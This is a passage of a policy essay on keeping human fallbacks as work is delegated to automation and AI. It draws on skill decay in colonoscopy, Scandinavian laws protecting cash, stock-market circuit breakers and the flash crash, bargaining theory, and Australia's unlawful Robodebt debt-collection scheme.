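The equation in Park and colleagues' paper implies that people recover capability at roughly the speed at which they lost it. This contradicts the paper's most alarming claim, that a society that delegates for a decade would need centuries of practice without AI to recover. The paper puts the climb from zero to half of full capability at about 2,000 time steps, apparently because it assumes that people keep learning at the very slow pace at which they begin. In the equation, learning speeds up as skill returns, and solving it with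 the same values gives about 92 steps. Under full delegation, capability takes 69 steps to fall from 0.8 to 0.1.

That recovery requires them to stop delegating for the whole period, but under the second equation they return to using AI as long as a better one is available. In this model, people stay dependent mainly because they keep preferring the better tool, and they could relearn the work if something stopped them from delegating it. Recovery would be harder if the last people able to teach the work had retired, which would correspond to a smaller *ε*.

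Despite these faults, the model is useful for thinking about a practice rule, because for that purpose it only has to assume that people learn by doing and forget what they don't do, which few would dispute. The exact percentages aren't very reliable, but they suggest that a token amount of practice may not be enough when AI takes over most of a job. A supervisor could check this by regularly testing people without the AI.

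Such tests would also detect slow change, which an availability monitor can't. For example, a clinic could decide in advance to reduce its use of AI if unassisted detection fell below 25 per cent. The Polish figures would have triggered that rule within months, even though all the machines were working.

### Being able to take over and having a say

A practised pilot can take over the aircraft when the automation fails. This protects the passengers, but it gives the pilot no say over how much of the flying is automated. Airlines, manufacturers and regulators decide that. An airline could give its pilots excellent training and still automate a little more of each flight every year.

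In the colonoscopy studies, too, control over when the AI was used did not depend on how good the doctors were at finding adenomas. In Poland, the AI switched on and off automatically by date, so the doctors did not choose when to use it. The patients did not choose either, because the trial had permission to go ahead without asking for their consent. In Norway, the doctors had to switch the system on themselves, and some disliked its warning sound.

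Skill can still allow people to refuse automation. Bainbridge knew of an automated plant where the operators would switch the process to manual control at night. They could do this only because they still knew how to run the plant, but managers could prevent it by being present.

Suppose a regulator requires a bank's loan officers to decide a fifth of all applications without AI. The bank then keeps people who could take the work back, which makes its delegation to AI easier to reverse in practice. The officers gain a little leverage because the bank needs them for the required decisions and for emergencies, and they can draw on recent experience to challenge a lending policy. But they have this leverage only while the rule lasts, and the board still decides what happens to the other four fifths. A rule that firms must staff and exercise their fallbacks would have the same limit unless it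 also gave someone the right to reduce automation.

People can also have influence over work they can't do themselves. A patient can't perform a colonoscopy, but she could have a right to refuse AI in hers. That right is worth much less if the clinic no longer employs a doctor who can find adenomas without AI.

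## Cash and card payments in Scandinavia

A customer who wants to pay without a card needs a shop that still takes cash, just as a patient who wants to refuse AI needs somebody who still offers care without it. Swedes and Norwegians have almost stopped using cash, and both countries now protect it by law, partly so that people can pay when digital systems fail. Sweden has also arranged for cards to work without a data connection. Both cash and offline cards let people buy food during an outage, but only cash lets them pay without a bank or a card company.

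### How cash went out of use

The Riksbank, Sweden's central bank, regularly asks people how they paid for their last purchase in a shop. Its *Payments Report 2026* (2026) reports that 40 per cent paid cash fifteen years ago, 10 per cent in 2023 and 5 per cent in 2025. Cards, including those stored on phones, now account for about 92 per cent. For Norway, Naked Capitalism's *Norway, One of World’s Most Cashless Economies* (2024) gives a cash share of 3 per cent, and the Riksbank's current figure is 2 per cent. In the euro area, cash is still the most common way to pay in shops.

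The decline in cash use is partly self-reinforcing. Danmarks Nationalbank, Denmark's central bank, explained in *The role of cash in a society with low usage of cash* (2023) that a shop has to keep change, store its takings safely and deposit them however few customers pay in cash, so each remaining cash payment costs it more. Some shops stop accepting cash, which gives people less reason to carry any. A third of the small Swedish businesses that the Riksbank surveyed in 2025 did not accept cash, and about half of those had stopped within the past five years.

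Seven in ten Swedish households say they could manage without cash. Yet nearly half of the people surveyed dislike the decline in cash use, up from 36 per cent in 2022. The Riksbank thinks Russia's invasion of Ukraine may have made them more aware of crises.

### New duties to accept cash

Norway strengthened the right to pay in cash on 1 October 2024. Norges Bank, the central bank, lists exceptions including vending machines, unstaffed premises and purchases above 20,000 kroner. Since May 2025, businesses that refuse cash have risked a fine. Norges Bank calls cash crucial for emergencies because it is the only way to pay if electronic systems fail completely. The government also wanted to help people who can't or won't pay digitally.

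Swedish law was looser. Cash is legal tender there, but the Riksbank's *Can shops refuse to accept cash?* explains that freedom of contract let most shops refuse it. A government inquiry proposed a duty to accept cash for food, medicine and public charges such as passport and health care fees. The law that took effect on 1 July 2026 is narrower and, according to the Riksdag's *The possibility to use cash to be improved (FiU39)*, covers food shops and chemists with staffed checkouts, with some exceptions. Banks must also help businesses obtain change and deposit their takings. Parliament asked the government to investigate extending the duty to some public services.

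Norway and Sweden both tie the duty to accept cash to the presence of staff. A Norwegian shop that replaced all its employees with machines would be exempt because its premises were unstaffed, and a Swedish food shop that removed its last staffed checkout would probably be exempt too. The right to avoid electronic payment therefore depends on shops not automating the work of their staff.

### Cards that work offline

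Sweden's other fallback, offline card payment, started on the same day as its cash law. According to the Riksbank's *Increased possibilities to make offline card payments in Sweden* (2025), a payment terminal must still first try to contact the customer's bank for approval of each purchase. If it can't get through, the chip in the card can approve the payment, provided the customer uses the physical card and enters the PIN.

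Two limits reduce the risk of offline card payments. The first applies to each purchase. The card networks agreed to aim for a limit of at least 2,000 kronor, and the bank that issued the card, not the shop, bears the risk of offline payments up to that limit. The second applies to total offline spending, which the card's chip tracks until the next online approval resets it. This ceiling is meant to cover at least a week of a household's essential shopping. Shops must be able to store offline payments for up to seven days.

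By July 2026 seven card issuers had joined the scheme, along with Visa, Mastercard and the main grocery and pharmacy chains. The Riksbank's *Offline card payments* (2026) reports that the scheme covers the vast majority of Visa and Mastercard cards that these issuers have given to adults. It applies to purchases of food, medicine and fuel from staffed stations.

The scheme doesn't work with cards on phones, which 18 per cent of Swedes used for their last purchase in a shop, or for people whose bank will only give them a card that needs a connection. Swish, a Swedish service for paying by phone, also needs a connection, and the Riksbank is looking into an offline version. Shops need their own electricity supply if the power fails along with the connection.

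Denmark's offline card system had a real test in May 2026, when a technical failure at the payments company Nets disrupted card payments. Danmarks Nationalbank's *Danes are paying more digitally* (2026) reports that many grocery customers never noticed. This was very good for shoppers, but it also meant that many of them learned nothing about how much they depended on cards, just as a levee keeps out the small floods that would remind residents of the risk.

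### What has changed so far

It is too early to judge either of Sweden's July 2026 measures. The 5 per cent figure for cash use comes from a survey in September 2025. In April 2026 Svensk Handel's *Acceptans av kontanter som betalmedel* (2026) found that 85 per cent of 300 retailers accepted cash, slightly fewer than in 2023. The Riksbank's figure for small businesses is lower, at 67 per cent, probably because its survey included restaurants and hairdressers, while half of Svensk Handel's sample sold groceries. The Norwegian figure of 2 per cent comes from a report for 2024, so it reflects little of the effect of a law that came into force that October.

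Denmark has required shops to take cash since 1984, so it offers a longer test. Danmarks Nationalbank expects that the duty is part of the reason Danes use more cash than Swedes and Norwegians. The duty may have slowed the decline of cash, but cash still fell from 23 per cent of payments in Danish shops in 2017 to 9 per cent in 2025.

Access to cash got worse in Sweden in 2025. Bankomat, which the banks own, began moving its own cash, and between May and September up to 30 per cent of its machines were out of service at times. Yet the regulator found that the banks still met the legal requirement that 99.7 per cent of people live within 25 kilometres of a place to withdraw cash. The banks could count ICA supermarkets towards this requirement, which made up 41 per cent of withdrawal points that December but serve only customers of two banks. The Riksbank also cites a calculation that banks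 could close 838 cash machines in Sweden's three largest cities and still meet the requirement.

The target measures how far people live from a place to get cash, not how many people could get it in a week when everybody wanted it. The cash system could therefore lose most of its capacity and still meet the target.

### Whether offline cards make cash unnecessary

Some officials and businesses think offline cards weaken the case for cash. In 2023 Danmarks Nationalbank concluded that a cash system able to replace cards in a crisis would not be worth the cost. People carry little cash, most cash machines need the same networks that would have failed, and shops would soon run out of change. But Danish cards could already cover most people's basic spending offline for about ten days.

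Svenska Bankföreningen, the Swedish bankers' association, quoted this conclusion in *Bankföreningens synpunkter på Kontantutredningen* (2025). It called offline cards the best solution and argued that people who don't use cash in daily life can't be expected to rely on it in a crisis. It also noted that after the Russian invasion, Ukraine's central bank urged people to pay digitally because the bank thought this was safer and more reliable during the fighting. Svensk Dagligvaruhandel, the grocers' association, took a milder position in *Remiss avseende Kontantutredningen* (2025). It accepted that cash is necessary for now but said that other technology might later meet the need better.

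This is a strong argument about outages, but the bankers have a stake in it, since they say they have no workable business model for cash. Their point about daily habits is also partly circular, because people use cash less when banks and shops make it harder to use, and the low use then becomes a reason not to protect it.

The Riksbank replies that Sweden needs both cash and offline card payments. In *Remissvar om Finansdepartementets promemoria Kontantutredningen* (2025), it supported the duty to accept cash as well as the work on offline cards, since cash also serves people who are shut out of digital payments. It advises each adult to keep about 1,000 kronor at home and to pay in cash regularly, so that shops and transport companies stay used to handling it. Danmarks Nationalbank (2025) also became "slightly more focused on cash" after events in Spain and Portugal in 2025, and began to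 suggest an amount for people to keep.

Many Danes seem to be keeping cash as an emergency supply. Between 2023 and 2025, the share of Danes holding more than 1,000 kroner in cash rose from 33 to 41 per cent, while the share of shop payments made in cash continued to fall. Banknotes kept at home will help in an outage, but keeping them there doesn't fund the cash machines and security vans that would let people use cash every week.

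If cash is protected only as a precaution against outages, good enough offline cards would remove the reason to protect it. Other reasons for keeping cash would remain. A committee on payments argued in the Norwegian government's *NOU 2024* (2024) that keeping some payments anonymous protects privacy, because nobody can then see everything a person buys. Danmarks Nationalbank, which judges cash by whether it makes payments safe and efficient, does not count anonymity as a benefit in its own right.

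Another reason to keep cash is that people can lose access to bank accounts. Swedish banks may refuse or close an account if they suspect money laundering, for example. A customer can appeal, but the Riksbank reports that the appeals board often takes about six months, while a bank has to give only two months' notice. Someone who wins may therefore have gone four months without the account. An offline card wouldn't help during that time, but the person could still buy food with cash.

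### Exit and voice

*Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), by the economist Albert Hirschman, gives the classic account of why alternatives matter even to people who don't use them. When an organisation is getting worse, people can leave (exit) or stay and press for improvement (voice). A complaint carries more weight when the person making it could leave.

Denmark's 1984 duty to accept cash fits this reasoning. The country introduced it together with a new national payment card, the Dankort, and Danmarks Nationalbank says the duty was meant to give the card competition. Customers who disliked the card's terms could keep paying in cash.

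Hirschman also saw that exit can weaken voice. He noticed that Nigeria's railways kept performing badly despite competition from lorries, and suggested that the customers most likely to complain had switched. Similarly, if the few people who object most strongly to digital payments use cash for everything, banks could lose little business and hear fewer complaints from people who still pay digitally. An exit gives people more influence when much of the public could use it than when a small minority always does.

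### Dividing 100

Bargaining theory makes the point with numbers. Suppose people and the operator of a system can produce benefits worth 100 by cooperating. Without a deal, people could get 30 some other way and the operator could get 10. Cooperation therefore adds 60. If the two sides have equal bargaining power, each gets what it could have had alone plus half of that gain:

*people's share* = *a* + (*T* − *a* − *b*)/2

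*T* is the total, *a* is what people could get without a deal, and *b* is what the operator could get without one. People receive 30 + 30 = 60, and the operator receives 40.

If people's fallback then decays to 5, cooperation adds 85, so they receive 5 + 42.5 = 47.5. They have lost 12.5, even though the system works as well as before and they never used the fallback.

| Situation | *a* | *b* | *T* | People receive | Operator receives |
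|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 30 | 10 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| People's fallback decays | 5 | 10 | 100 | 47.5 | 52.5 |
| It decays and the system becomes more reliable | 5 | 10 | 110 | 52.5 | 57.5 |
| Only the operator's fallback improves | 30 | 30 | 100 | 50 | 50 |

This is the best argument that fallbacks protect human influence. It also shows how a sturdier main system could do harm. If offline cards made payments more valuable but led a country to give up cash, people might end up with less than before, as in the third row. But with a fallback of 5, people would be as well off as at the start if the total reached 125. Somebody who finds cash a nuisance may also think cards are easily worth the loss.

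The result also depends on what kind of fallback people have. In many economic models of bargaining through offers and counter-offers, the option of walking away for good matters only if it is better than the deal a party would get anyway. If people would get 50 from a deal, a threat to leave for 30 isn't credible, so they lose nothing when the 30 falls to 5. But a fallback that supports people during the dispute does raise their share, much as strike pay helps a union hold out. Cash can work this way. A supermarket chain arguing with its card company over fees could ask customers to pay in cash for a month and then go back to cards, provided enough customers could get cash.

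The example also treats people as a single party. One shopper who gives up cards costs Visa almost nothing, and one shopper can't keep cash usable, because that depends on shops accepting it and banks handling it. Anyone who pays by card for convenience slightly weakens a fallback that everybody shares. This is a reason to protect cash by law rather than leave it to individual choice.

### Whose outside option improves

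A fallback can improve one party's outside option without improving anyone else's. Offline card payments help shoppers, shops and banks during an outage. But they don't help a customer whose bank closes the account, and they don't make Sweden less dependent on Visa and Mastercard, whose rules the scheme relies on. Sweden has no national card network. An offline version of Swish would strengthen Sweden's position with foreign card companies, because Swedish banks own Swish and it settles payments through the Riksbank. But it wouldn't give customers any more power over Swedish banks.

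The duty to accept cash mainly helps citizens. It lets them buy food and medicine without a bank's approval, but it burdens shops that would rather not handle cash. It may also help the shops a little, since customers who can pay in cash give them an alternative if card fees rise.

If "people" is replaced with "loan officers", the table's last row describes the officers' position once their bank has a second AI provider. Keeping the officers in practice would help them, but it would let loan applicants avoid the model only if applicants also had a right to ask for an officer. The cash laws gave shoppers a similar right.

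### When delegation is reversible

All of this concerns what people could do if they wanted to. In October 2026, Sienicki and Sienicki proposed testing for the same thing by checking whether delegation is reversible in practice. They look for other ways to get the work done, effective decision rights, and institutions able to revise the arrangement.

Sweden's reliance on cards is only partly reversible by this standard. Shoppers now have a right to pay cash for food and medicine, but not in most other shops. Danmarks Nationalbank reports that even in the Netherlands, where cash is central to crisis planning, the central bank thinks cash could cover at most half of shop payments in a crisis. Sweden uses so little cash that it would probably struggle to match that at short notice, though it might rebuild its cash system over several years if it were willing to pay for it.

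Sweden does better on institutions, since parliament could still change course after fifteen years of declining cash use. But it acted while the change was cheap. The grocers' association said that its members already took cash wherever they practically could, so for most of them the law only made an existing practice compulsory. Bringing cash back would have cost far more if shops had already sold their safes and the last cash transport company had closed.

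A rule that kept people making loan decisions would also cost least while banks still employed loan officers. But it would look least necessary then, because anyone who wanted a person to decide their application could probably still find one.

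## Trading halts in automated stock markets

If people agree in advance on a limit that triggers a rule automatically, the rule doesn't have to look necessary on the day it takes effect. Since 1988, stock exchanges have had circuit breakers that stop trading when prices fall too far in a day. Computers now do most of the buying and selling in these markets. A similar rule might limit how much work people delegate to AI, but circuit breakers respond only to sudden changes.

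### How the halts work

On 19 October 1987 the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6 per cent. The exchanges responded with circuit breakers, which halt trading across the whole market. Under the current rules, all US stock trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500, a broader index, falls 7 per cent below its previous close. A fall of 13 per cent stops it for another 15 minutes, and a fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Each 15-minute halt can happen only once a day, and neither can start after 3.25 p.m.

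A second rule, called limit up-limit down, covers individual stocks. It sets a band around a stock's average price over the previous five minutes, and nobody may trade outside that band. For most large companies the band is 5 per cent either way, so a stock that has averaged $100 can trade between $95 and $105. If the price reaches the edge and stays there for 15 seconds, trading in that stock pauses for five minutes. The band moves with the average, so a stock that falls slowly enough can lose far more than 5 per cent in a day without a pause.

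### The flash crash of May 2010

The second rule was a response to a crash that lasted less than half an hour. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints a summary of the official report. At 2.32 p.m. on 6 May 2010, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500, worth about $4.1 billion. Its algorithm was set to sell 9 per cent of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. The whole sale took 20 minutes, whereas the first 75,000 contracts in an earlier sale of similar size, for which the company had placed some of the orders by hand, took more than five hours.

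High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and then traded them rapidly among themselves. This raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster even though few other buyers had appeared. The price fell by more than 5 per cent in four and a half minutes. An automatic rule at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back, and the price soon began to recover.

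Many firms that normally stood ready to buy individual stocks had their own automatic pauses. When these pauses came at about the same time, some stocks had almost no buyers left, and a few sold for a penny. Some firms went back to trading by hand, but volume had risen nearly tenfold, and their staff could keep up with only some of the stocks. The staff may have been as skilled as ever, but there were too few of them for the amount of trading that computers had made possible.

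The market-wide breaker never tripped because its lowest trigger was then a 10 per cent fall in the Dow, which fell about 9 per cent at most. The rules didn't allow that halt after 2.30 p.m. anyway. Five weeks later the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, approved five-minute pauses for individual stocks. Limit up-limit down later replaced these pauses. In 2012 the exchanges also lowered the market-wide triggers from 10, 20 and 30 per cent to the present levels.

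### Four halts in March 2020

The new market-wide triggers went unused until the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when 7 per cent falls in the S&P 500 halted trading four times in eight trading days. On 16 March the index reached the 7 per cent limit one second after the market opened.

In a filing published by the SEC (2021), the New York Stock Exchange argued that the halts had worked and that the rules should become permanent. It relied on a study by a group of exchanges and industry advisers, which found that trading in more than 9,000 stocks had halted on time and that every stock in the S&P 500 was trading again within 15 minutes of the end of each halt. Second-to-second price swings soon fell to about the level of other turbulent days that spring. The opening and reopening auctions together handled about as many shares as a normal opening auction in January, so the halts do not seem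 to have driven buyers and sellers away.

This is good evidence that the halts did no obvious harm, but weaker evidence that they calmed traders. Volatility often subsides after a shock, and nobody knows how those days would have gone without a halt. The evidence also comes from the exchanges, which were evaluating their own rule.

### Whether a limit attracts prices

Halts may also make the falls they are meant to interrupt more likely. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) built a mathematical model of investors who know that trading will stop at a certain price. As the market nears that price, trading surges and volatility rises sharply, which makes a halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. One explanation is that investors sell early because they fear being unable to sell during the halt. Chen and colleagues also found support for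 the model's predictions in market data.

According to the abstract of a draft paper, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are "circuit breakers" overrated?* (2023), the effect of circuit breakers on investors' welfare depends on why people trade. A halt hinders those who trade to share risk, but it can help when much of the trading is irrational speculation.

China's experience fits the magnet effect. In January 2016 it introduced a market-wide breaker with a 5 per cent limit. The breaker tripped on two of its first four days, according to MIT Sloan, and the authorities quickly abolished it. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts failed to stabilise the market and contributed to volatility. However, *The cooling-off effect of price limits in the Chinese stock markets* (2018) reports the opposite effect for China's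 daily limits on how far a stock's price can move.

The American study found no sign of a magnet effect at 7 per cent. On 11 March 2020 the S&P 500 fell by 6.07 per cent and then turned back. On the four days with halts, it fell further after trading resumed, which suggests that it was heading past 7 per cent anyway. But those were the only five days since the new rules began on which the index fell by at least 6 per cent, too few to establish whether the effect exists.

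### Computers and floor traders

Computers already did most of the trading when the pauses for individual stocks began in 2010. Brattle Group's *Trading at the speed of Light* (2011) puts high-frequency trading at under 10 per cent of US stock trades at the start of the 2000s and over 70 per cent of volume about ten years later. The research firm TABB Group estimated that its share peaked at 61 per cent in 2009, according to WatersTechnology's *The Industry Needs to Come Together on Policing Itself*. By 2016 it was about 55 per cent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *High Frequency Trading*.

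These figures leave out slower kinds of computer trading, so their decline doesn't mean that people took the work back. In *Written Testimony to the United States Senate*, TABB's chief executive said that virtually all US stock trading was automated (Tabb, 2012).

Futures markets have better figures because the exchange's data distinguish automated orders from manual ones. *Automated Trading in Futures Markets* (Haynes and Roberts, 2019) reports the automated share of trading volume for two periods, each from November to October.

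| Type of futures | 2014–16 | 2016–18 |
|---|---|---|
| Stock indexes | 71.6% | 73.7% |
| Interest rates | 66.8% | 71.2% |
| Energy | 57.5% | 66.5% |
| Metals | 54.1% | 67.6% |
| Agriculture | 48.5% | 55.5% |

In stock-index futures, the manual share of trading fell from 27.5 to 25.1 per cent. Both periods come after the 2012 rules, so the table shows that automation continued under the rules, but not whether the rules sped it up.

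The New York Stock Exchange still has human traders on its floor, and the pandemic made it possible to test whether they matter. On 23 March 2020, five days after the fourth halt, the exchange closed the floor and continued trading electronically. *Does Floor Trading Matter?* (Brogaard, Ringgenberg and Roesch, 2025) compares the stocks affected by the closure with a control group, before and after it, so turmoil that hit both groups equally would cancel out.

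Without the floor traders, the gap between buying and selling prices widened. The University at Buffalo (2023) reports that pricing errors, which are temporary departures from what a stock seems to be worth, also rose by 2 to 6 per cent. The exchange later reopened the floor in two different partial steps, which helped the researchers look for the cause. Their results suggest that traders pass on valuable information when they meet in person. Roesch adds that clients can let a floor broker use some judgement when trading for them.

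Human traders therefore still improved the market, but the exchange could manage without them. Lincoln Daily News' *Will U.S. exchange trading floors still be relevant post-coronavirus?* reports that the exchange did not lose significant market share while the floor was closed. Floor traders would have had little bargaining power if they had threatened to walk out.

Halts do leave some decisions to people. In March 2020, staff from the exchanges and regulators stayed on a conference call throughout each halt, and employees in Chicago stopped the futures market by hand about a minute after the trigger. Trading firms had 15 minutes to check their data and decide what to do next. But these decisions are rare and are about how to resume automated trading rather than how much of it to have. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, has also questioned whether people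 are fast enough to supervise the market. Its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* (2013) says safeguards built around human judgement and speed need reassessing.

### A fall of 0.1 per cent a day

The market-wide breaker compares each day's prices with the previous day's close. Suppose the S&P 500 falls by 0.1 per cent every trading day for two years, or about 504 days. The part of its value that remains is

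0.999^504 ≈ 0.60

The index has lost 40 per cent, but no single day's fall came near the 7 per cent limit. A breaker that measured the fall from the first day would have tripped on day 73.

For stock prices, this is mostly what the exchanges want. A halt is meant to interrupt a panic, while a slow fall gives investors time to think and may simply reflect lower profits. But a panic can also be spread over several days. *Critical Market Crashes* points out that a large crash can result from consecutive days of losses, and that some countries with strict circuit breakers in 1987 had some of the largest total losses.

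Slow change once made the American breakers more sensitive. The exchanges originally set the triggers in points, and the lower one, 250 points, was 12 per cent of the Dow in 1988. As the Dow rose, 250 points became a smaller percentage of it. The exchanges raised the trigger to 350 points in early 1997, but that October it stopped trading after a fall of only 4.54 per cent. SEC staff concluded that the triggers were much too low. The exchanges now recalculate them every day, which stops them from drifting but also means that small falls on successive days never add up to a halt.

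A bank could lose its human decision-makers in the same way. If the share of loan decisions it automates rises by 0.1 percentage points every working day, no single day looks unusual, but after two years the share has risen by 50 points. Laws that require firms to report only sudden, serious incidents would not cover this change either. Governments likewise often overlook creeping crises, which develop slowly before they erupt.

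### A breaker for delegation

One remedy is to attach a circuit breaker to a slow variable, a quantity that changes gradually and determines how much disturbance a system can take. For example, a supervisor could act when a bank makes more than 80 per cent of its loan decisions without a person. The limit would have to be fixed, not set relative to a recent average.

A limit of 80 per cent, rather than 60 or 95, is hard to justify. Exchanges have reset their triggers three times since 1988, even with decades of daily prices to guide them, and supervisors have no comparable record of societies that delegated too much. Supervisors could choose a limit by testing what staff can still do without AI, as a clinic might with its endoscopists. A known limit might also have its own magnet effect if banks hurried to automate before a freeze.

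Supervisors and banks would also have to agree on what counts as a decision made without a person. The Congressional Research Service notes that high-frequency trading has no legal definition, which may partly explain why estimates of it differ so much. In the flash crash, someone at the mutual fund company chose the algorithm, which then placed all the orders. A regulator could count that as one human decision or as many automated ones. A bank could also stay under the limit by having an employee click "approve" on every recommendation.

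The hardest problem is what to do when the circuit breaker trips. A stock exchange can halt trading because the same trading can resume 15 minutes later, but switching off a loan model for 15 minutes would not bring back any underwriters. A circuit breaker for delegation to AI would work better if it froze further automation and required the bank to train people, and it would have to trip early. Suppose retirements reduce the human share of decisions by 10 percentage points a year and a new underwriter needs two years of training. To keep the human share from falling below 20 per cent, the breaker has to trip when that share is 40 per cent. If it tripped at 20 per cent, humans would be making none of the decisions by the time the first trainees finished.

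There would also be pressure to raise the limit. After the trading halts of October 1997, the exchanges agreed that the triggers were too low and replaced them within six months. They had good reasons, but banks would probably make the same argument the first time a circuit breaker stopped them from automating.

### Did halts make automated trading acceptable?

If halts reassured the public and politicians, they may have helped automated trading avoid much tougher rules after the 2010 flash crash. The timing offers some support for this. According to ThinkAdvisor (2010), when the official report on the crash came out that October, SEC chair Mary Schapiro said it reaffirmed the steps regulators had already taken, but she also said they had to consider further measures. The CFTC proposed stricter controls on automated traders in 2015 but dropped them in *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal*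 (2020). Members of Congress introduced bills to tax financial transactions, but none became law. Industry lobbying or doubts about their merits could also explain why these proposals failed.

There is better evidence that automated trading would have grown anyway. It grew fastest in stocks before the pauses of 2010, although the older market-wide breakers already existed. Brattle Group says high-frequency trading took off after the SEC made rules for electronic trading venues in 1998. Tabb credits a later SEC regulation, which forced the New York Stock Exchange to compete with its rivals, with cutting the exchange's average time to complete a trade from about 11 seconds in 2005 to under a millisecond in 2012. High-frequency firms' US revenues fell from about $7.2 billion in 2009, the year before the flash crash, to $1.3 billion in 2014. Deutsche Bank researchers cited by Investment Executive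 mainly blamed rising costs and competition.

The futures figures point to the same conclusion. Between the two periods in the table, automation grew by 13.5 percentage points in metals and only 2.1 in stock-index futures, although the stock market's circuit breakers halt trading in stock-index futures but not in gold or copper. The comparison is rough, because metals had more manual trading left to automate and futures exchanges have their own price limits.

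Trading halts may have helped protect automated trading once it was dominant, but they don't seem to have made it dominant. Halts could matter more for AI in lending, which is at an earlier stage than automated stock trading was in 2010, if supervisors treat a good emergency stop as a reason to allow more delegation to AI.

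## Automated debt collection in Australia

A trading halt responds to a price that moves too far too fast, but a system can also do great harm while its software works as its designers intended. Between 2015 and 2019, the Australian government used an automated process that became known as Robodebt to unlawfully claim debts from about 433,000 people who had received benefits. Government lawyers had advised against the method before the scheme began. It ended after two of the people affected went to court.

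### How the scheme worked

In Australia, a person's benefit payment depends on what they earned in each fortnight, which they report themselves. Employers separately tell the tax office how much they paid each worker, often as a single figure for the year. The Department of Human Services, which paid the benefits, had compared the two sets of figures for years. It picked out about 20,000 suspicious files a year, and a member of staff checked each one, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for detailed pay records.

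Robodebt cut out most of this work. According to the overview of the report by the Royal Commission into the scheme (Tasmanian Times, *Report*, 2023), when the employer's figure didn't match a person's own reports, the department told them to go online and explain the difference. If they didn't reply, couldn't explain it or confirmed the employer's figure, software divided that figure evenly among the fortnights it covered and treated the average as their real income. Any benefit above what that income allowed became a debt. The department could add a 10 per cent penalty and collect the money from later benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

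An example with invented benefit rules shows how this affected people with uneven earnings. Suppose the benefit is $500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for each dollar earned above $100 in that fortnight. A woman earns $1,500 a fortnight for 13 fortnights and claims nothing. She then loses her job. For the other 13 fortnights of the year she earns nothing, reports this, and correctly receives the full $500.

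Her employer reports $19,500 for the year. Spread over 26 fortnights, that is

$19,500 / 26 = $750

The software now gives her an income of $750 in every fortnight when she was out of work. This is $650 over the limit, so it concludes that she should have received $325 less each time:

13 × $325 = $4,225

The penalty brings the debt to about $4,650, though she owes nothing. The employer's figure and the arithmetic are both correct, and the $4,225 would have been correct too if she had earned $750 in each of those fortnights. The error comes from assuming that income is steady, when many people claim benefits because theirs isn't.

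She then has to prove the software wrong, perhaps with payslips from five years ago. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off its letters to push people online, and it sent some letters to old addresses. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that Felicity de Somerville, a former nurse, lost $11,500 from her bank account overnight in 2017, although she had agreed to a payment plan.

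Robodebt also had ordinary technical faults. It sometimes deleted income that people had declared or counted the same earnings twice, and the website occasionally went down. Fixing the outages would only have helped the department raise unlawful debts faster. When the online system couldn't cope, the department brought in many temporary staff to handle enquiries, who were in effect a human fallback that kept the scheme going.

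### What it cost

In its June 2026 judgment in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), the Federal Court of Australia put the unlawful debts at no less than A$1.763 billion. The government had collected about A$751 million of this from 381,000 people. The judge also noted many documented deaths connected with the debts.

In 2020 the government promised to refund what it had collected and cancel the remaining debts. A class action settlement in 2021 added about $112 million. The Royal Commission then made public thousands of documents, many of them new to the claimants' lawyers. These supported a further claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had not cared. The court therefore set aside the old settlement and approved a new one worth up to $548.5 million on top of the $112 million. Of the new amount, $475 million is compensation, which about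 125,000 registered claimants will share, according to SBS. The court expects the last payments by July 2028, thirteen years after the scheme began.

In July 2023, the Commission called Robodebt "neither fair nor legal" and found dishonesty and collusion to hide its lack of a legal basis. The Ombudsman, the appeals tribunal and other official checks had not hindered it. The government had expected the package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years, but it had overestimated the number and size of the debts.

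### Warnings from 2014 to 2019

Two departments were involved. Human Services ran the scheme, and the Department of Social Services was responsible for benefits policy.

| Date | Warning | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2014 | Social Services' lawyers advised that the law required actual fortnightly income | A February 2015 briefing told ministers the law would have to change. Within weeks, the Cabinet proposal said it would not and left out averaging |
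| 2015 | Only about 40 per cent of people in the pilots made contact | Human Services launched the online version in 2016 without properly evaluating the pilots |
| December 2016 to January 2017 | Journalists, welfare groups and a member of staff reported false debts | Ministers attacked critics in the media, and the head of Human Services insisted that the method had not changed |
| January 2017 | A Human Services lawyer concluded that the law did not permit averaging | The head of the department stopped a request for outside advice |
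| January to April 2017 | The Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, looked into the scheme | Social Services supplied new advice supporting averaging. The Ombudsman raised no legal objection, and ministers cited his report as proof |
| From March 2017 | Tribunal members ruled that averaging alone could not prove a debt | Human Services corrected those cases and carried on |
| August 2018 | A law firm's draft advice said averaging was not permissible | Nobody had the advice finalised or acted on it |
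| March to September 2019 | Government lawyers, and finally the Solicitor-General, agreed that averaging could not prove a debt | The government conceded in court and stopped raising debts from averages alone in November |

The tribunal rulings show that a department can be corrected hundreds of times without changing course. The tribunal's first level heard cases in private and did not publish its decisions, but an appeal to the next level would have made them public. Terry Carney, a law professor who made some of the rulings as a tribunal member, told the University of Sydney (2023) that the government avoided appealing any of 220 such decisions for that reason. A minister's speech in the Department of Social Services' *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission* gives the Commission's count as 424. Each person who won had their own debt reconsidered, but other people kept receiving the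 same kind of letter.

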